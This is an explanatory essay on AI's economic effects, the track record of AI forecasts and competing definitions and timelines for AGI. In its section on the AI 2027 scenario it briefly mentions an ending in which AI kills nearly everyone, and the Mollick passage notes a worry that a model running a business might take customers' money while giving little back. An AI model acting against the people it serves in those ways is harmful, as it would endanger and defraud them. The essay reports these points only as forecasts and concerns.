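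Anthropic has made a similar bet. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, which is more than its current run rate. Its operations roughly broke even in the third quarter, with a loss of $567 million, while OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year.

### What a crash would show

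In a financial bubble, investors pay more for assets than they will ever earn. The technology behind them can still be excellent. British railway shares lost more than half their value after 1845, but the trains kept running. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but internet use kept growing every year.

A crash in AI shares would show that investors had expected too much profit, or expected it too soon. They could be wrong about that even if AI kept improving, because competition might pass most of the benefit to customers. Better evidence against the technology would be customers using AI less even as it got cheaper. High share prices, like a crash, are weak evidence about the technology because they mainly reflect what investors expect. Anthropic's shares, for example, were trading 45% above their initial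 price in early December.

A crash in AI investment would leave less behind than the railway and fibre-optic crashes did. Track and cable last for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply and keep using them, whereas AI servers lose much of their value within about six years. A crash could also slow research by cutting the supply of new chips.

### Developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment on AI and productivity found that AI slowed software developers down, although almost everyone had expected it to speed them up. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

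The trial took place before agents became useful, so we can't infer from it whether AI slows developers down now. The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured matters more today, because much of the evidence on AI and productivity consists of people's own estimates.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

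METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. But if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

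METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers found it hard to report how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

Some developers turned down money to avoid working without AI, which is evidence that it speeds them up. The first trial weakens this evidence, because it showed that developers can enjoy a tool that slows them down. METR judged that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. That seems right, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

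In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, presumably because some of the extra work mattered less. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey respondents weren't the people in the trial, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

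### The claim that 95% of company pilots failed

In the summer of 2025, news outlets around the world reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots had failed. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences, and a review of over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

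The GenAI Divide (2025) reported that 60% of organisations had looked into custom AI tools for a particular job, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. The remaining 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that did run a pilot, about one in four succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had put one into use, or about four in five of those that ran a pilot.

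"Success" meant that users or executives credited the tool with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day might easily fall short of that. People at conferences aren't a random sample of business, and the project develops technology for AI agents, so it had some interest in concluding that existing tools were inadequate. The report supports the claim that many companies in early 2025 struggled to turn custom AI tools into measurable gains, but not a failure rate for business in general. It is also out of date as a guide to what agents can do now.

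### Firms, jobs and total output

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a US Census Bureau estimate of about 18% at the end of 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found 69% in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The surveys covered different firms and asked different questions, and the Census sample includes many small businesses, which are less likely to use AI.

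How much people use AI matters more. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If all workers used AI that much and did twice as much in that time, they would gain 1.5 hours' worth of output in a 40-hour week, or just under 4%. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives predicted, AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%.

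The Census Bureau also asked firms how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months. In answers from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*). Most of those firms didn't use AI. If all the changes happened at the 18% that did, almost a quarter of AI users reported a change in employment, with about as many reporting increases as decreases.

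In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence available by about June. They found small and mixed effects on jobs, mainly among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. The AI buildout has had clearer effects, raising the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to add to inflation.

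Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the finished building is useless, so a rise in GDP during the boom is poor evidence that AI has made anyone more productive. National accountants subtract imports from GDP, and much of the equipment is imported. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that these imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

Later data show a little more change. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reported in November that output per worker was rising fast in a few AI-heavy American industries while their payrolls shrank. This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing workers, but these industries may already have been following different trends before AI arrived. In October the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI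 as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026)). The harm may also not show up in layoffs, since Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing staff.

### Why the effects are still small

AI's effect on the economy is hard to see in national statistics partly because AI revenue is still small. At $200 billion, it is about 0.2% of the world economy. Even if customers got three dollars of extra output for every dollar they spent on AI, the gain would be only about 0.6% of world output, built up over several years.

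That leaves the question of why people don't buy and use more. A formula from the forecasting literature helps here:

productivity gain = share of work AI can do × share of that work where firms use it × average cost saving

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only 0.66% in total over the following decade. He multiplied three estimates: the share of tasks exposed to AI (about 20%), the share of those that could be profitably automated within the decade (23%), and the average cost savings on those tasks (14.4%). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points every year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the disagreement to those inputs.

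If diffusion is slow, the middle number stays low for years after AI becomes able to do the work. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect this, and the precedent they usually cite is electricity. American factories began switching to it in the 1890s and didn't finish until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee. If AI isn't yet good enough for real jobs, the first and last numbers are low, and firms are right not to use it more.

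Experiments on single tasks don't settle this. A tool might let programmers write code 10% faster, but the firm gains little if the code then waits for review. Soto and colleagues offer this bottleneck as one reason why gains on tasks haven't led to broader gains. Executives' short weekly use of AI also fits both explanations, because an executive may not have learned to use it or may have tried it and given up.

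The timing of revenue favours the capability explanation, at least for software. Coding agents became useful around the end of 2025, and Anthropic's revenue run rate then rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in seven months. Once the product worked, customers evidently adopted it within months rather than decades. Outside software, even the best models fell short of a normal professional standard when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. Lack of capability was probably the main obstacle to using AI in most jobs until late 2025, and may still be.

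Slow diffusion better explains the gap between what this year's coding agents can do and their measured effect on the economy. Most of the surveys cover the period before these agents became useful, or only the first few months after, so their results would be much the same whether or not AI was about to transform office work.

The two explanations may also be hard to separate. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes an argument by Alex Imas and co-authors that AI has to become competent both at individual tasks and at coordination within firms. AI that had reached only the first threshold might do each task well but still leave people to divide up the work, chase missing information and combine the results. To an outsider, the firm would look slow to adopt AI.

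### Statistics that would separate the explanations

Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries more and less exposed to AI, and for a lasting change in jobs among exposed workers. Those figures would show that large effects had arrived, but not why they had been delayed. The comparisons in this table would be more useful for identifying the cause of the delay.

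| Statistic | If slow diffusion is the main obstacle | If capability is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker at firms that keep using the same model | Rises as they gain experience and reorganise | Stays flat until a better model arrives |
| Output at heavy users compared with similar light users | Much higher | Only slightly higher |
| Staff per dollar of sales at new firms compared with old ones in the same trade | Much lower, because new firms can organise around AI from the start | About the same |
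| Weekly hours of AI use after a company's trial ends | Keep rising | Level off or fall |

The second comparison needs care, because Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive used AI more. A large employer could avoid this problem by giving AI agents to randomly chosen offices first and comparing their output with that of the other offices a year later. It would have to measure finished work, such as claims settled or accounts closed, rather than how much faster staff felt they were working.

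## How past expectations turned out

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on total employment and output by now. They have done much worse at predicting what AI would be able to do. Critics of hype usually cite the 1960s, when some of the field's leaders expected far too much, while optimists cite the 2020s, when most experts expected too little.

### Early promises and funding cuts

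In July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed. After about 50 attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to grow into a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

Some researchers made forecasts that were just as bold. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early ones to their original sources in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing ever better machines by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. By 1970 he had moved the date to about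 1994. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Disappointment led to funding cuts. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after the critical report of 1966, and Britain stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities after the report of 1973. Funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on what simple networks could not do.

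The next boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and many AI companies closed over the next few years.

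### How common over-promising was

Muehlhauser found that predictions of human-level AI were less common than the field's reputation suggests. They peaked between 1956 and 1973. Enthusiasm in the 1980s was mostly about useful programs for narrow tasks. One collection of published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992 that gave a date for anything like human-level AI.

Some famous quotations also mislead. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. The most notorious forecast comes from a 1970 Life magazine article that quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first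 name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, still lists the quotation as a failed forecast by Minsky.

The boldest forecasters didn't represent the whole field. In 1972 researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that. So almost three quarters didn't expect it within 20 years, although people now attribute that mistake to their generation. Muehlhauser points out that most early papers on AI made no forecast, perhaps because people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

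This history is therefore some evidence that the most quotable forecasts tend to be the worst, but only weak evidence that AI researchers always promise too much.

### Radiologists, robotaxis and 90% of code

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped start the deep learning boom, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has admitted the mistake, according to Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. Programs did become good at reading scans, but Hinton mistook that task for the whole job. Radiologists also talk to doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

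Self-driving cars fell behind schedule in much the same way. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and a safety monitor in each. Its rival Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, which showed that the technology could work, but extending it to other places was slow.

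In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within about six months. When that time was up, he said this was already true within Anthropic and some other companies, and later clarified that he meant many teams, not all. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* describes this as obfuscation. Anthropic's own figures give little support to his claim, since Claude's share of the company's new code was a little over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. His forecast was wrong, but much closer than a forecast of no change would have been.

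AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by early September, and four had failed. The failures were Hinton's, Amodei's, Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce that year. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which often get attention because they are extreme. The annual State of AI Report grades its own, less dramatic forecasts for the coming year. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Most were for something to happen within a year, so a failure usually means the forecast was too early.

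### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. In 2023 Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no bias toward dates that were too early or too late. AI had reached six milestones earlier than expected and had missed the expected date for another six.

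Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly new respondents. AI reached nine milestones earlier than they expected and none later. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five of the nine, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. The experts also gave future dates for things AI could already do, such as winning at top-level poker.

Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds right for how hard a task seems, and give a similar one whenever someone asks. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. This habit causes small errors while progress is slow and large ones when it speeds up.

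The 2016 panel's forecasts look worse now than when Alexander graded them. AI proved a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2026. The 2016 panel's median date for this was 2066, and the 2022 panel's was 2037.

#### The tournament of 2022

People with proven forecasting skill did no better on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly about politics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the tournament in detail. Participants worked in teams for four months, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for it. They made the last changes to their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

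The table shows the probabilities forecasters had given to the actual results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
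| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were closely related, because the same improvement in language models produced all of them. The participants' four errors therefore came from one large mistake about how fast such models would improve. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities puts the chance of all four results at about 1 in 32,000, but that calculation assumes the results were unrelated.

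Superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants were no more accurate than a formula that continued the current trend.

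#### Mathematics

The largest forecasting errors of recent years were in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 21 months after the survey. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the result covers only fluids driven by an outside force. Even without that result, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, according to Todd.

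Experts disagreed widely on such questions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would soon make this kind of progress, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

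One of the best forecasts came from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who predicted in 2020 that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, a date that now looks conservative. He based this on computers having overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that people took the forecast for a joke because it rested on two data points.

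#### Todd's own forecasts

In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). He expected faster progress than most of the panel, but still greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming.

| Question | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
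|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of those errors may have caused right answers to be marked wrong, so part of the later rise in scores could come from the corrections. But the corrections can't explain why models had already passed Todd's 2026 forecast by the end of 2025.

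Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, as does a jump from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of points each year will therefore predict very little progress when scores are low. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a similar mistake in 1963, when he wrote that people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

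#### A correction that may have gone too far

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Less than two months later, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her prediction much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

The best public models reached about 27 hours on METR's new tasks in November, which is close to her first forecast and far below her second. But she was predicting performance on tasks like those in the old set, which are easier. Models might well manage 100 hours on tasks of that kind, but METR doesn't have enough long ones to test this. So she may have been right to revise her forecast, though the published figures don't show it.

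### A year of mostly accurate forecasts

Forecasters can do well when they have a recent baseline and only a year to look ahead. Epoch AI reviewed predictions about 2025 that 421 people made around the end of 2024. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, where they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%.

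The forecasters were less accurate on questions about revenue and public opinion than on questions about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their enthusiasm doesn't seem to have given them an advantage in a year of fast progress, because respondents who expected human-level AI later did about as well as the rest. They did slightly better, in fact, though the difference could easily be chance.

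### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed forecast of very fast progress. In its month-by-month scenario, unreliable coding agents appear in 2025 and improve until they can do AI research themselves. Each generation then helps build the next, and AI goes from human-level coding to superintelligence in about nine months, by December 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

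*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits him with foreseeing, in a 2021 essay written before ChatGPT, the spread of chatbots and models that reason in written steps.

The AI 2027 scenario contains many numerical predictions, so its pace can be compared with actual progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after its publication. At 70% to 90% of that speed, this would take 36 to 46 months, which means superintelligence would arrive between about April 2028 and February 2029.

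That calculation assumes that the later part of the story would be delayed by the same proportion as the earlier part, and there is no particular reason to expect this. The part that has been graded is mostly about better benchmark scores and growing companies, which several other forecasters also predicted. Nobody can yet grade the distinctive claim, which is that AI research would then start to accelerate itself within months.

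The accuracy of individual predictions also varied widely around the average. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the leading company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up programmers. The AI Futures Project attributes part of this overestimate to its starting point. It wrote the scenario before METR published its finding that AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025, so it assumed a speed-up that may not have existed. The project is grading its own predictions, but it has published enough detail for others to dispute the results.

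### Three supposed stalls

People have said at least three times since 2022 that progress was stalling.

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022. ChatGPT followed in November and GPT-4 the next March.

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was less of an improvement than the company had hoped. The reports were accurate. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, a modest advance, and OpenAI's pretraining improved slowly until 2026. But it was a mistake to infer from the slowdown in pretraining that AI as a whole would stop improving. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%.

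The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 was mostly about expectations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, was still arguing against talk of a stall a month later. METR's figures support him. The best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought that to about 82 minutes by August. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes, so the model that convinced many people of a slowdown was ahead of the long-run trend. Useful coding agents arrived about four months after GPT-5.

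This record is a good reason to distrust the next announcement of a stall, particularly one based on a single model or method, but it doesn't show that a stall can't happen. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a pattern will continue as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). After three recoveries in three cases, that is 80%, which leaves a one in five chance that the next reported stall is real. The formula is crude, but three cases can't justify confidence much above 80%.

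### Whether almost everyone underestimated AI

Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had expected too little of AI over the previous 18 months, except the leaders of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

The conclusion holds for the forecasts Todd examined, but his choice of period and questions made it more likely. His period starts in early 2025, soon after progress sped up and before forecasters could know the faster pace would last. Alexander found no such bias when he graded the forecasts of experts polled in 2016. Most of Todd's questions are about mathematics, programming and revenue, and several concern the same few models, so one surprise can be counted as many separate errors.

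Forecasts about the physical world and whole jobs have more often overestimated progress, as with radiologists and robotaxis. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier AI forecasting tournament. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI companies' revenue. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of the year, while the latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic total about $131 billion. Aschenbrenner expected a single company to reach $100 billion by mid-2026, a prediction that *How did Leopold do* grades as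 his clearest miss.

### What past errors say about the next forecast

Forecasters learn from their mistakes, sometimes abruptly, so moving all their dates earlier won't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Correcting a forecast that has already been corrected could make it worse, which may be what happened to Cotra's.

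Individual sceptics have changed their minds too. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a leading tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting could still be right, but AI is now much closer to disproving it.

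Past forecasts about AI show overconfidence more clearly than they show bias in one direction. In late 2024 the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about the future of AI, and told them to answer with a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) found the ranges so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. This was true both of people who expected AGI soon and of people who thought AI was a fad.

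Someone making a forecast for next year should therefore probably start from the recent trend, allow a wide range on both sides, and treat checkable tasks separately from jobs and machines in the physical world. This approach helps much less with forecasts of AGI. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their views on the risks of this century. The next set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the AI experts at 9%.

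## How close is AGI?

It will be easy to check what Bostrom says in 2030, but much harder to settle whether AGI exists by then, because people define it differently. Today's best models are nearly AGI under some definitions and lack something basic under others.

### Four definitions applied to one model

Claude Fable 5.2 makes a good test case because outsiders have tried it on ordinary work as well as on benchmarks.

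OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fable 5.2 falls short of that, since it didn't meet the standard for employees when Hong tested it on Epoch AI's own work. Mollick asked it to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. Then it read public agendas from 201 governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in. But he stopped before testing whether the model could run the business, because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them little in return. He suspects that a few hours of human work a week would fix this, but a highly autonomous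 system wouldn't need that help.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale of AGI levels instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, and the highest level outperforms everyone. The researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging and thought Competent came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Fable 5.2 is arguably Competent. Epoch AI's staff are probably better at their own tasks than the median skilled adult, so a model could fail Epoch AI's standard and still be Competent. The requirement to learn new skills is a bigger obstacle, since Fable 5.2's parameters stay fixed after release.

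In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, including Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt, compared AI with a well-educated adult. They scored ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories. Unless the notes an agent keeps count as memory, Fable 5.2 would also get zero for this and could score at most 90. It would probably score well below that, because the best models still make mistakes about what is in a picture.

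Adding up the points also lets strong abilities hide a missing one. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article mentions a scoring method that penalises uneven profiles and cuts GPT-5's result from 57% to about 24%.

| Definition | What the system has to do | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | No |
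| Google DeepMind's "Competent" level | Match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | Borderline |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | No: 90 out of 100 at most, unless notes count as memory |
| Mollick | Match most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer | Almost |

These verdicts partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI is not a useful milestone. A later model could gain the missing points for memory without any immediate change in the economy. The objection is weaker against a threshold defined by a specific consequence, such as an AI company being able to dismiss its researchers without slowing down. If a company reached that point, outsiders would learn something important about what to expect over the following year, whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

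### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts events of this narrower kind. Its "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A more demanding category is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

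Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 10, 2026). The table compares this with other forecasts, including one from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public.

| Source | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
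| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | "Imaginable" in 2027, "plausible" in 2028, possibly not until the mid-2030s |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI better than people at essentially everything | A few years at most, if the exponential continues |
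| Metaculus | December 2025 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a text-only Turing test and a few other fixed tests | October 2027 |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | A system that can learn like a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Experts on the LEAP panel | 2025 | A "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks | 23% chance |
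| Steven Byrnes | 2025 | AGI from a simple idea that nobody has found yet | 5 to 25 years |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Median 2116 |

Many of these forecasts are old. The survey took place two years before useful agents appeared, so its respondents formed their ideas of what is hard before seeing such agents.

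### Why the dates don't line up

The questions in the last two rows are almost the same. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. Yet the median for occupations is 69 years later. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption can't explain the difference. People may picture a list of exam-like problems when they read "tasks", and a nurse or a judge when they read "occupations". If the wording changes the answer this much, neither date can be a considered estimate.

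Automated AI research is also distinct from AGI. AI could take over research at Anthropic while being unable to manage a café or rewire a house. Some forecasters expect automated research to produce AI that can do everything else within a year or so, while others expect a long delay because experiments must be run and factories and robots built. Someone who predicts automated research in 2028 and someone who predicts AGI in 2040 might therefore agree about everything that happens before 2030.

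*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, on the personal website Futures of Intelligence (2026), shows that one author using one set of evidence can arrive at very different dates depending on how AGI is defined. It gives 2031–34 for AI that can do knowledge work and software engineering, and a median of 2038–48 for AI with effects on the scale of an economic revolution. Its claim that most debates about timelines are really about definitions goes too far, because Sutskever and Hassabis have fairly similar systems in mind and their dates could still be 17 years apart.

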